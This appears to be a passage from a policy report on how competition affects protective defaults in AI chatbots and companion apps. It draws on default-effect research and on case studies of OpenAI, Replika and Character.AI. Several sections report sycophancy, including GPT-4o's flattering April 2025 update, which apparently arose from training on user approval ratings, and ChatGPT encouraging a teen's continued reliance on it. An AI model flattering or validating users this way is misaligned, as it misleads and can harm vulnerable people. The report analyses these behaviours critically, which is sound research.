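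Users are much more likely to resist a chatbot that questions their own conduct. A friendlier tone may not help. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied the warmth of the replies and found no significant difference in participants' ratings of the replies or their willingness to return. This kind of protective default has a commercial cost, at least while users judge the chatbot by how the conversation felt.

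A company that makes its chatbot less affirming may lose its most vulnerable users to a rival first. Noshin and colleagues searched one forum for words related to flattery and found that users facing trauma, mental health problems or isolation often sought out affirmation. This method can't show how common the behavior is, but these users resemble the people among whom JCOTS found documented harm. Such users can react strongly when a chatbot changes. De Freitas and colleagues note that people described something like grief when Replika removed erotic role-play, and some ChatGPT users protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o.

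In the experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, the effects of sycophancy were no stronger among people with weaker social ties, so protecting only an identifiable vulnerable group would leave many other users exposed.

None of these experiments tested break reminders, age assurance or privacy defaults. The participants were also adults, so the results provide little evidence about what teenagers want or what parents would choose for them.

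Letting people pick a style would not remove the conflict, since most participants in the three-way test picked the sycophantic chatbot after trying the alternatives. But the test required them to choose, and users of a real product rarely have to. If a company made the neutral style the default and offered the flattering one in a menu, the result would depend largely on how many people opened the menu.

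## Whether protective settings stay on

A company can offer a protective setting for years while most of its users switch it off. In the formula for the protection a market delivers, this lowers *k*, the share of people with a default who keep it on. How far *k* falls depends on how strongly people stick with presets and on whether the company prefers that they switch.

### How strong the default effect is

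People may keep a preset because changing it takes effort, because they don't pay attention to it, or because they take it as a recommendation. They may also see it as something they already have, so giving it up feels like a loss.

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 comparisons of opt-in and opt-out defaults, covering 73,675 people. Presetting an option raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average, or about 27 percentage points where the choice was yes or no.

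The results varied so much that the average is a poor forecast for any single setting. The preset significantly raised uptake in 46 comparisons, had no significant effect in ten and lowered it in two. It worked better for consumer decisions and worse for environmental ones. It also worked better when people took it as a recommendation or as the status quo.

In *The Limits of Defaults*, White and colleagues (2021) found that presets had a larger advantage when people decided quickly, and little or none when they took longer. People should therefore be most likely to keep a protective preset when they clear a pop-up in seconds, and least likely when the preset blocks something they have wanted for weeks, such as romance with a companion app.

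*The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2000), the classic field study of defaults, examined a large American company that began automatically enrolling new employees in its pension plan in April 1998. Among employees with 3 to 15 months' service, 37% of those hired in the year before the change had joined the plan, compared with 86% of those hired in the year after it. The company also shortened the waiting period for joining, but a separate comparison suggested this made almost no difference.

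Automatic enrolment raised participation most where it had been lowest, from 13% to 80% in the lowest-paid group. But the company also preset a contribution of 3% of pay, and 76% of the new participants stayed at that rate. Only about a tenth of earlier participants had chosen it. The average contribution among participants fell from 7.4% to 4.4%, partly because the new participants included people who would otherwise have saved nothing. But Madrian and Shea estimate that about 12% of new employees were contributing 3% when they would have picked another rate. A weak protective preset could similarly lead cautious users to accept less protection than they would have chosen themselves.

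### When the company wants users to switch

Willis (2014), in *Why Not Privacy by Default?*, argues that the pension default in that study held because the employer had little reason to talk anyone out of the plan. In her account, a default tends to fail when someone has a strong interest in the user's choice and can also shape how the user makes it.

Her main example is bank overdrafts. American regulators required banks to get a customer's agreement before charging overdraft fees on cash withdrawals and one-off debit card purchases. Without it, the bank declines the transaction at no cost to the customer. The regulators cited the success of automatic pension enrolment and expected most people to keep the default. But the rule was meant to help the low-income customers who overdrew most often, and they appear mostly to have given up the protection.

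Many people who accepted overdraft coverage misunderstood what they were agreeing to. In a survey that Willis cites, 60% said that avoiding a fee for a declined card was an important reason, although no such fee existed, and 64% wanted to avoid bounced cheques, which the overdraft rule didn't cover. Almost half accepted the coverage at least partly to stop the bank's marketing.

This example also shows a problem with using *k*, which is an average. One industry consultant estimated that the poorest 10% of account holders paid 90% of overdraft fees. If only those account holders had given up the default, *k* would have been 90%, but the default would have protected only the people who paid the other 10% of the fees.

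The same banks easily kept customers in a default that benefited the banks. The law lets banks share some of their customers' financial data unless the customers opt out. Most customers dislike such sharing, but only 0.5% had opted out, according to a 2001 news report.

The American Do Not Call registry shows that many people will leave a default when leaving is easy. Telemarketers may call people by default, but people registered ten million numbers in the first four days, and 72% of Americans had registered by 2007. Telemarketers had reason to resist, but the Federal Trade Commission runs the registry, and a telemarketer needs written consent to resume calling someone who has joined it.

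Willis lists many ways for companies to influence these choices. The table gives some of them, with hypothetical versions for a chatbot.

| Tactic | Willis's example | Possible chatbot version |
|---|---|---|
| Make refusal tiresome | Dutch websites blocked their content until visitors accepted tracking, and over 90% did | Repeat the request at every login |
| Use a confusing name | Banks sold "bounce protection" under a rule that did not cover cheques | Call training on private chats "personalisation" |
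| Present the switch as avoiding a loss | Banks urged customers not to "lose" their coverage before the new default began | Ask users to "keep" their current experience |
| Force a decision | Banks made new customers tick a box and gave existing ones deadlines | Block the chat until the user picks an option |
| Ask for a small exception | A website could request tracking "just for this one" site | Request permission to use a single conversation |
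| Ask late | Phone apps revealed what data they took near the end of installation | Ask after the user has spent weeks shaping a character |
| Stress the user's control | Google said that connecting accounts "puts you in control" | Put the same message above the consent button |
| Encourage delay, if the default suits the company | Banks reminded customers that they could opt out at any time | Say the setting will always be there |

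Regulators can ban some of these tactics, but Willis doubts they can keep up with companies. A company designs everything that surrounds the required notice, tests several versions and switches to another when one fails. In one experiment she cites, a 15-second delay between a privacy reminder and the decision canceled the reminder's effect. In the United States, protections for commercial speech also make it hard to ban persuasion that isn't misleading.

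Willis does not expect competition to solve the problem either. Websites with a well-known privacy seal were more intrusive than those without one, and Microsoft ran advertisements attacking Google for tracking people while reserving the right to do so itself. A protective default required by law could help, because users would learn that a company wants their data each time it asked for their consent. She still thinks most companies would earn more by collecting data than by competing on privacy.

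Her few cases differ in more than the company's motives. Overdraft coverage, for example, gives immediate help to people who are short of money, which may explain part of its appeal. She also concedes that the rules may have led some banks to stop charging overdraft fees or sharing data, a benefit that would not show up in opt-out rates.

### An experiment with consent banners

In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) tested several of these influences on real decisions. They had 563 American Chrome users install an extension that showed consent banners for cookies, the small files that websites use to track visitors. Participants first visited 20 assigned websites and then browsed as usual for a week. The extension randomly picked one of six banner designs for each new site and, where it could, passed the user's choice on to the site.

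The table shows results for the week of ordinary browsing. Each rate is the rate for a banner that displayed every option plus the design's estimated effect. The remaining users accepted only some cookies.

| Banner | Accepted all | Rejected all | Closed without choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All options shown | 61% | 14% | 22% |
| "Reject" hidden behind a click | 66% | 5% | 24% |
| "Accept" hidden behind a click | 18% | 23% | 52% |

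One extra click cut outright rejections by about two-thirds, while reordering or recolouring the buttons changed acceptance by less than 4 percentage points. A regulator with limited time should therefore look first for options hidden behind an extra click.

Hiding the "accept" button mostly led people to close the banner, so the amount of tracking depended on how the site treated closing. With "accept" hidden, about 70% of visits would end in full tracking if the site treated closing as acceptance, compared with 18% if it treated closing as refusal. Most American sites treat it as acceptance, but 52% of participants believed that closing the banner rejected the cookies, so many people who thought they had refused were sharing their data.

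Most participants accepted tracking even when refusing was just as easy. Farronato and colleagues therefore estimate that the best banner for users shows every option and treats closing it as acceptance. Compared with current American practice, this banner would be worth about $0.60 a week per user. Letting people choose once for their whole browser would add another $3.70 a week, mainly by saving time. In a later version of the paper, Lin (2026) reports that a European sample had similar attitudes to privacy and consent.

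These estimates measure how well a banner satisfies people's choices, after correcting for mistakes about what closing it does. They leave out any effect of one person's data on other people, and a user can willingly accept tracking that later causes harm. A default can therefore be the best by this measure without protecting users.

The experiment also suggests that a rule requiring consent would hurt newcomers most, because familiar companies could collect more data under the same rule. Participants were 3 percentage points more likely to accept cookies from an assigned site if they had heard of it, and a further 7 points more likely if they normally visited it. Manipulative designs did not widen this gap.

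Who writes the consent request may matter as much as its layout. Apple words its tracking prompt in a way that discourages sharing, and app makers get consent through it about 44% of the time. People may also refuse because they consider phone data more sensitive.

### When a stubborn setting pays

A company that profits from its preset can gain by making it as hard to change as the law allows, but it can also lose customers if they know about the difficulty before they buy. Chakravorty and Sappington (2024), in *Hotelling Competition with Avoidable Horizontal Product Differentiation*, work out when the gain is larger than the loss.

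They model two phone makers. One presets privacy and the other presets disclosure, which lets advertisers see what the user does online. Each consumer has a position *x* between 0, the strongest preference for privacy, and 1, the strongest preference for disclosure. Living with disclosure costs a consumer *t*(1 − *x*), living with privacy costs *tx*, and changing the disclosure preset costs *K* in time and effort. A customer of the second company therefore switches to privacy if:

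*tx + K < t(1 − x)*, or *x < 1/2 − K/(2t)*

Suppose the disclosure company has a good enough phone to serve the whole market. If it raises *K* by $1, it must cut its price by $1 to keep the customers who want privacy. But a further 1/(2*t*) of all customers now leave disclosure on, and each brings in extra advertising revenue of *R*. In the least profitable of the model's possible equilibria, the company gains from raising *K* only if:

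*R > 2t*

In a hypothetical example, *t* is $10 and the company raises *K* from zero to $2, which reduces the share of customers who switch to privacy from 50% to 40%. If *R* is $30, the company gains an average of $3 per customer in advertising revenue but charges each customer $2 less, so it profits from making the setting harder to change. If *R* is $10, it gains only $1 per customer and still charges $2 less, so it would do better to leave the setting easy to change.

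A company that presets privacy and serves the whole market has the opposite incentive. It earns more when customers turn disclosure on, so it wants its protective default to be easy to switch off. It can advertise privacy as its default and still profit from every user who changes the setting.

Settings that are hard to change can also weaken price competition. When anyone can change either phone's setting without effort, the two phones offer the same privacy, and the company with the better phone undercuts its rival and takes the whole market. If changing the setting is hard enough, each company may focus on the people who like its preset and charge them more. Suppose *t* is $10, *R* is $2, and the disclosure company's phone is worth $7 more than its rival's after production costs. If changing the setting takes no effort, the disclosure company serves everyone and earns $7 per customer.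 If changing it on either phone takes effort equivalent to $8, the market can split, with the disclosure company earning $13 on each of 65% of consumers. That averages $8.45 per consumer across the whole market, and its rival, which previously earned nothing, also makes a profit.

The argument changes for free chatbots, because their makers can't compensate users with a lower price, although they could offer more messages or features. More importantly, Chakravorty and Sappington assume that buyers know how hard the setting is to change. If users find this out only after joining, or never look, the company has no need to compensate them, and any extra revenue from their data gives it a reason to make the setting harder to change.

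### Data settings in AI products

Training on conversations meets both of Willis's conditions for a default to fail. The company wants the data, and it designs the menu, the notice and the request for consent. Too many users will therefore probably keep a default that allows training, and the company will easily undermine one that forbids it. Aaronson and Moreno checked four developers and found an opt-out at Google but none at DeepSeek. They did not list whether OpenAI's and xAI's users could refuse. DeepSeek was the only one of the four to claim in its technical documents that it did not use real user interactions for specialised training.

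An opt-out on a website is weak evidence that users are protected. Most people might use it, as they did with the Do Not Call registry, or almost nobody might, as with banks' data sharing. How many do depends on whether they know about the option, how many steps it takes and whether one decision covers every device and later version of the product. A company could publish the share of users who have opted out, which would be better evidence than the existence of the setting.

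The banner experiment suggests that when a chatbot asks to train on users' conversations, the way it treats people who close the request could affect how many end up sharing. If users behaved as the participants did with every option visible, 83% would share their conversations if closing the request counted as consent, compared with 61% if it counted as refusal. Fewer people might agree in practice because conversations can be more revealing than web visits, and participants were less willing to accept cookies on adult, political and government websites than on shopping sites.

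People also distinguish between uses of their data when they stop to choose. Among participants who accepted only some cookies, 83% allowed those for preferences and functions, but 7% allowed those for selecting advertisements. A chatbot that asks for one permission covering memory, training and advertising would hide that difference. Separate defaults would suit people better than a long menu, because only 3% of participants chose selectively when the cookie banner displayed all the main options. Willis notes that when Facebook added more detailed privacy controls, users became confused and more of them kept the defaults.

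Companies can use the same tactics on protections unrelated to data. A break reminder with a prominent "don't show this again" button encourages users to turn it off permanently when they most want to continue. A chatbot restrained by default could regularly suggest trying a "warmer" personality. In both cases, the company could truthfully tell a regulator that the protection is on by default, even as *k* fell month after month.

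### Parental controls and accounts for teenagers

The default effect works against parental controls that start switched off. To turn them on, a parent has to learn that they exist, find out which chatbot the child uses and often link two accounts. In the pension study, only 37% of recently hired employees had joined when they had to sign up themselves, even though their own money was involved. Parents may care more about their children's safety than employees do about pensions, but they also have to change settings in a product they may never have opened.

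A protective mode that the company applies automatically to teenage accounts avoids this problem. But the share of teenagers who stay in it would probably be lower than the 86% participation in the pension plan. New employees had no strong reason to leave the plan, while a teenager who wants romantic role-play has an obvious reason to leave the protected mode, and the company may gain if they do.

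Teenagers can also avoid the protected mode by giving a false age, sometimes with a parent's help. Willis cites research on an American law that stops websites from collecting children's data without a parent's permission. The research found that parents were helping their children lie to Facebook about their age. The share of known teenage accounts that keep the protections can therefore overstate how many teenagers are protected. For example, if seven million of a chatbot's ten million teenage users give their real age and 90% of those stay in the protected mode, the company can report that 90% of its known teenage accounts are protected. But the mode reaches only 6.3 million teenagers, or 63%.

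If a teenager needs a parent's approval to leave the protected mode, the decision goes to someone who doesn't profit from the change. This reduces the company's influence, much as the written-consent rule limits telemarketers. But if the company writes the request, it can still call the protected mode a "limited experience", put the approval button first and ask again the next day.

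## What AI companies did under competitive pressure

Several AI companies have publicly loosened, withdrawn or added protections since 2023. A weakened default shows that competition removes protections only if the company had a motive, such as a rival's gains or a usage target, and there is no better explanation. OpenAI's decisions are the best documented, largely thanks to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

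### The update that won its test

In April 2025, ChatGPT's default model was GPT-4o. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published guidelines for how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing an update to the model. The rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

OpenAI's engineers built many versions of ChatGPT and kept the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, giving different versions to different users and comparing the results. According to four employees, users preferred a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH and found it too quick to prolong conversations and to validate people in over-the-top language. OpenAI released it anyway, completing the rollout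 on 25 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the cause. During training, OpenAI scores a model's responses with several reward signals and adjusts the model to produce more responses that score well. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Combined with other changes, the new signal weakened the main one, which had held sycophancy in check. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that a model had to pass before launch, although Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022.

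The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. OpenAI says that its testers never explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some thought only that the model felt "slightly off". In both accounts, the company gave more weight to the A/B results than to its testers' doubts.

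Users complained almost immediately. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI softened the effect by editing ChatGPT's hidden instructions, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version from late March. But that version was one of the updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI kept the March update to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding, and it remained the default until August.

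The speed of HH's reversal supports the reputation argument, but only for changes that people could see. HH was a sudden jump in flattery and lasted three days. The March version stayed for months, even though it was flattering enough for Altman to criticise. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalised and three who died. These reports can't show how often the chatbot caused a crisis or which version was responsible.

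Neither account connects the April launch to a particular rival. A company that had planned to profit from flattery would probably not have withdrawn the new version so quickly, so a measurement mistake is the simpler explanation. Still, OpenAI chose the version that brought people back most often, and it turned out to be the most flattering. Selecting for approval weakened a protection that nobody had decided to remove, as it did in El and Zou's experiment with simulated audiences.

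### A cooler default and a growth target

GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, validated users less than GPT-4o did and pushed back against delusional thinking. In October, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared the two models and found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. From a sample of conversations after the launch, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It estimated that 0.15%, or about 1.2 million, showed signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT, though the two groups may overlap. With this many users, even a small change in the default's tone can affect many vulnerable people.

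Platformer's *OpenAI is a normal company now* (2025) reports that making ChatGPT less sycophantic reduced engagement, but gives no figure. Its author discloses having a boyfriend who works at Anthropic. Some users complained that GPT-5 was cold and that they had lost a friend. Within days of the launch, Altman let paying customers return to GPT-4o. The customers OpenAI had the most reason to keep happy could therefore opt out of the safer default, while everyone else kept it.

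Gemini grew from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October, while ChatGPT's usage levelled off. That October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he also said the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo included a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

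This closely resembles the two-company game, because a rival was gaining users and the head of ChatGPT saw the protective default as part of the problem. OpenAI therefore had a motive to weaken the default, but it is less clear whether it acted on that motive.

By the end of November OpenAI was letting customers choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". With GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, they could also adjust its warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI acknowledged that it had listened to people who preferred GPT-4o's style. It had already promised a choice of personalities in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the April update, so the idea can't have originated with the October memo, although the memo may have given the company a reason to hurry.

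Warmth is also different from sycophancy. A chatbot can greet someone cheerfully and still tell them that their business plan will fail. Platformer notes that OpenAI reported better responses from GPT-5.2 on suicide, self-harm and mental health. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people rated GPT-5.2 slightly above GPT-4o, so a safer model need not be less popular with ordinary users. OpenAI appears to have kept most of GPT-5's protections while making it easier for users to switch away from its cooler tone. The company has not released the usage data that would show how many people switched or whether they included those most at risk.

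The reprieve for GPT-4o lasted six months. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reports that OpenAI scheduled the model's retirement for 13 February 2026, when 0.1% of users were still choosing it every day. He calculates that this was about 100,000 people, using an estimate of 100 million daily users. The figure would be 800,000 if based on the 800 million weekly users of late 2025.

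The remaining GPT-4o users protested strongly. They objected to GPT-5.2's extra guardrails and its manner, and some tried to build their own copies using GPT-4o's API. But OpenAI risked losing only a very small part of its audience by retiring the model. That share may have been small as much because of the default as because of people's preferences, since GPT-4o was available only to subscribers who selected it. OpenAI waited until the default had moved almost everyone to newer models before it retired GPT-4o.

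### The adult mode that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI's restriction on erotica dates from its dealings with Replika, which built its companion app on OpenAI's technology. In 2020 Replika was charging for erotic messages, and distressed users wrote online that they needed their companions to manage depression or suicidal feelings. Some OpenAI employees thought the arrangement was too risky, while others argued that adults should be free to choose. The companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI prohibited developers from using its tools for "adult content".

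In October 2025, the month of the Code Orange, Altman announced that verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI planned to launch this "adult mode" in December, then postponed it to the first quarter of 2026. In late March it shelved the feature indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which relays reporting by the Financial Times, describes several objections:

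- Some employees doubted that the feature fitted OpenAI's mission to benefit humanity.
- Advisers warned that erotic conversations could create unhealthy attachments with serious effects on mental health.
- Investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside".
- Engineers found that models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios, which were hard to filter out.

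OpenAI also faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. In a document for investors that same week, the company listed the lawsuits among the main risks to its business.

OpenAI also had trouble identifying children. The Next Web gives an error rate of about 10% for the company's age-prediction system. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the system was at one point mistaking minors for adults about 12% of the time. With around 100 million teenagers using ChatGPT each week, that rate would have classed about 12 million of them as adults. The two figures may come from different dates or measure different things, since a general error rate also includes adults mistaken for children. OpenAI responded that its system met industry standards and that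 no such system could be foolproof.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* reports that the advisory board unanimously opposed the plan in January, and that OpenAI had already told its members it intended to go ahead despite their concerns. Their opposition was not enough to stop the project. By March the company also had to consider the investors' doubts, the unsolved technical problems, and legal risks that it now had to describe to potential investors. Given this order of events, these other concerns may have mattered more than the advisers' objections.

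OpenAI may also have cut adult mode because it was an expensive consumer project. The company closed its video generator, Sora, in the same week, and investors wanted it to concentrate on combining ChatGPT with coding tools.

ChatGPT's ban on erotica has lasted so far. According to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), adult mode still had no launch date in September. It remains doubtful whether a complete ban protects adults. The case for keeping it was much stronger for the teenagers whom the age system would have let into adult mode.

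### Protections for teenagers, announced and tested

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, which automatically applies protections to users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom its system estimates to be under 18. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI promises that the chatbot will not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Parents who link their account to their child's can set "Quiet Hours", when ChatGPT is unavailable, and receive alerts in some high-risk situations. Teenagers cannot turn off the filter for sensitive content.

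OpenAI already faced lawsuits when it launched ChatGPT for Teens. ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026) reports that Florida had sued the company in June for failing to address risks to minors, and that several families had sued over deaths and injuries. OpenAI had been adding protections for teenagers for about a year, so no single lawsuit explains the product.

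Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute was already testing ChatGPT that summer, which allowed it to compare the chatbot before and after the launch. For Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), testers sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half in each period. Three child psychiatrists first decided which of 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a doctor, and chose 201. The testers sent these from accounts registered to 13-year-olds:

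| ChatGPT's response | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave a hotline, a professional or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The institute's headline finding, that ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the referrals it should have made, reflects only a small change since before the launch. The share of needed referrals it made fell from 77% to 74%, a difference of about six prompts. Hotline referrals fell by more, about 20 prompts, and the drop was concentrated in a few subjects, including depression. The share of replies naming a hotline fell from 63% to 3% for depression but rose from 4% to 58% for substance use.

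There is no obvious commercial motive for leaving out a hotline number. Replies were about half as long after the launch, which may explain some of the omissions. The institute also acknowledges that OpenAI could have changed the underlying model between the two periods. OpenAI told Fried that its own larger dataset showed ChatGPT displaying hotlines to under-18s more often during the period studied (*Not safe for kids*, 2026).

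The results for protections that reduce usage are more relevant to competition. Testers saw only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in single chats of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions spread across several chats, although ABC7 San Francisco describes the feature as a nudge after 90 minutes of activity within three hours. If ChatGPT counts only the time spent in one chat, as the institute suspects, a teenager who keeps opening new chats may never see a reminder.

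The new written standard also did not stop ChatGPT from talking like a friend. When a tester said their friends thought they talked to it too much, it answered "You don't have to stop talking to me", exactly as it had before the launch. ChatGPT was much firmer about romantic and sexual role-play and refused every direct request in both periods, but it still played along when a tester treated it as a partner and asked whether it was cheating.

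Some of the other findings are in dispute. Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no parent received an alert. OpenAI replied that two accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. The institute then found that some of its accounts had been linked for longer than that and others had not, which weakens the result. On accounts with weeks of such conversations, testers received four alerts. Two came before the launch, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after. The two after the launch came within an hour of testing on those topics.

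Testers also spent seven days posing as young teenagers on accounts registered to 19-year-olds. They sent about 1,000 prompts, some of which gave their age as 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies but never moved the accounts into the teenage version. OpenAI told Fried that its system combines many signals and can take up to two weeks to decide, with some weaker protections in the meantime. The test was therefore too short to show that the system fails, but it does show that a child who enters a false birthday can go at least a week without the full protections.

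The institute and OpenAI also disagree about the purpose of "Study Hours", a setting that lets parents choose when new chats open in a mode that guides pupils through a problem instead of giving the answer. A teenager can leave this mode by deleting "@study" from a message. The institute treats this as a failure, while OpenAI confirmed that the exit is intentional and that it never meant to lock teenagers into the mode. When testers asked for homework help outside this mode, ChatGPT usually suggested switching to it but then completed all 80 assignments, compared with about 80% of them before the launch.

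ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates. Common Sense Media still gave ChatGPT its worst rating, "unacceptable risk". The institute's head, Tom Siegel, thought that OpenAI's plans could still lead the industry but that the company had not put enough engineering behind the announcement. OpenAI had extended the default to more people, but the harm the default prevents for each of them, *e* in the formula for the protection a market delivers, remained uncertain and was probably smaller than parents assumed.

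### Companion apps

OpenAI's rule against erotic role-play did not end it on Replika, which kept offering it after the two companies stopped working together. In early February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. That month, Replika blocked erotic role-play for users everywhere, though its chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, denied that the order was the reason. Many users were distraught, and in late March the company restored the feature only for people who had joined before 1 February.

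That date divided customers by what they stood to lose. People who joined later had no erotic relationship with a companion to miss, so the company risked little by keeping the restriction for them. Existing customers had formed attachments and could cancel their subscriptions. OpenAI made a similar concession when it returned GPT-4o to paying users. Both companies kept the protection for people who had shown little interest in avoiding it and lifted it for the most attached users, who may also have been most at risk. A more charitable explanation is that removing a companion overnight can itself do harm, so a gradual withdrawal may have been safer.

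Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025, although competition gave it a reason to keep its teenage users. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) attributes the ban to growing pressure from lawmakers and a series of lawsuits. The company risked losing about a tenth of its audience, and the commercial loss could have been proportionally larger if teenagers spent more time on the app than adults did.

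The ban's effect on use is hard to establish. Anand's remark about losing much of the under-18 audience concerned the earlier, milder restrictions. In *Teens are upset that they can’t speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*, Jones cites an estimate of 184 million monthly website visits around the time the ban began, but that total includes adults and repeat visits. The company's bankruptcy a year later is also a poor measure, because in its court filing the company blamed high costs as well as possible legal liabilities and regulation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026).

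Some teenagers may have stayed to use features the ban did not cover. In a lawsuit against the company, the Kentucky Attorney General alleges that a new feature called Stories let under-18s set up romantic and explicit scenarios between characters. If that is correct, some of this content remained available to them after the ban removed conversations. Others could have entered a false age or switched to another product. One alternative is Grok, which offers AI companions inside the social network X. Grok has also drawn investigations over sexualised images, and Common Sense Media (2026) found that it did a poor job of identifying users under 18.

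Teenagers could have moved to less protected apps after the ban, but to find out whether they did, researchers would need to follow the same users before and after it, as Brown and colleagues did with visitors to adult websites. In De Freitas and colleagues' tests, PolyBuzz gave manipulative replies to users' goodbyes more than twice as often as Character.AI. A teenager who switched from Character.AI to PolyBuzz could therefore have ended up with less protection than before the ban, even though Character.AI had become stricter.

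### How the cases divide

Several defaults changed more than once, so the same product can appear under different outcomes.

| Outcome | Default | Main pressure | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | Replika's block on erotic chat, for existing users (March 2023) | customers' protests | concern about abrupt loss |
| Weakened | GPT-4o's restraint on flattery (spring 2025) | measures of approval and return visits | training error, no sycophancy test |
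| Weakened | GPT-5's cooler tone, through a return to GPT-4o and new personalities (2025) | complaints, growth of Gemini | earlier plan to offer choice |
| Restored | GPT-4o's restraint, in part (April 2025) | public ridicule | concern for users' safety |
| Restored | GPT-5's tone, for those still using GPT-4o (February 2026) | not clear | low use, lawsuits |
| Kept | ChatGPT's restriction on erotica (March 2026) | investors, lawsuits | technical problems, cost-cutting |
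| Kept | Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors (from November 2025) | lawsuits, lawmakers | small share of users |

In ChatGPT for Teens, OpenAI kept the refusal of sexual role-play, but hotline referrals became rarer and the break reminders may never have worked as described.

In the table, no leading company openly dropped a protection for everyone because a rival had done so. Companies weakened protections less visibly, such as by changing training or letting the customers who complained most opt out. Protections that survived despite a likely loss of usage usually did so amid lawsuits. This pattern supports the view that market rules decide the outcome somewhat more than it supports the other two views, but seven entries from three companies are too few to settle the question.

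The reported cases are also a selected sample. Journalists hear about a change when users protest, employees talk or a family sues. They don't hear about a company that keeps its chatbot restrained for years, or one that makes its chatbot slightly more flattering every month. Suppose companies weaken 50 defaults, 10 conspicuously and 40 slightly. The press reports eight of the conspicuous changes and two of the slight ones. After the bad publicity, companies reverse six of the eight conspicuous changes and no others. Anyone relying on the news would conclude that companies reverse 60% of such changes, when the true figure is 12%.

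OpenAI also faced several pressures at once in October 2025. It was losing ground to Gemini, facing a wrongful death suit and hearing from users who missed GPT-4o, so its decisions that month don't show the effect of any one pressure. Better evidence would come from comparing companies that faced the same competition under different laws, or from measuring the same product every month. The Youth AI Safety Institute's two rounds of testing are a start, and they recorded changes in hotline referrals and homework help that OpenAI's announcement had not mentioned.

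## Industry codes and voluntary promises

When ChatGPT's growth stalled in October 2025, OpenAI had no agreement with its rivals that would have stopped it from loosening GPT-5's restrained tone. An industry code is meant to be such an agreement, in which competitors set a minimum level of protection and each gives up the chance to win users by going below it. The code has no legal force, so a company will follow it only while breaking it would do the company more harm than good.

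### How a code could hold without law

In a single round of the two-company game, both companies drop the default. If they compete month after month, each can promise to keep the default until the other drops it, and then to drop it for good. The threat is believable because a company whose rival has dropped the default earns 8 by dropping it too and only 6 by keeping it.

Let *δ* be what a company thinks $1 of next period's profit is worth today. If both companies keep to the code forever, each earns 10 in every period, which is worth:

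*10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10 / (1 − δ)*

Breaking it earns 13 once and 8 in every later period:

*13 + 8δ + 8δ² + … = 13 + 8δ / (1 − δ)*

Multiplying both by 1 − *δ* shows that keeping the code pays if 10 ≥ 13 − 5*δ*, or *δ* ≥ 0.6. A company that values next period's profit at 60% or more of this period's will therefore keep its promise.

If the rival needs two periods to detect the breach, the company that broke the code earns 13 twice before its profit falls to 8. The condition becomes 10 ≥ 13 − 5*δ*², so *δ*² must be at least 0.6 and *δ* at least about 0.77. For a delay of *n* periods, the condition is *δⁿ* ≥ 0.6. A ten-period delay raises the threshold for *δ* to about 0.95. If the rival never notices, breaking the code is more profitable however patient the company is.

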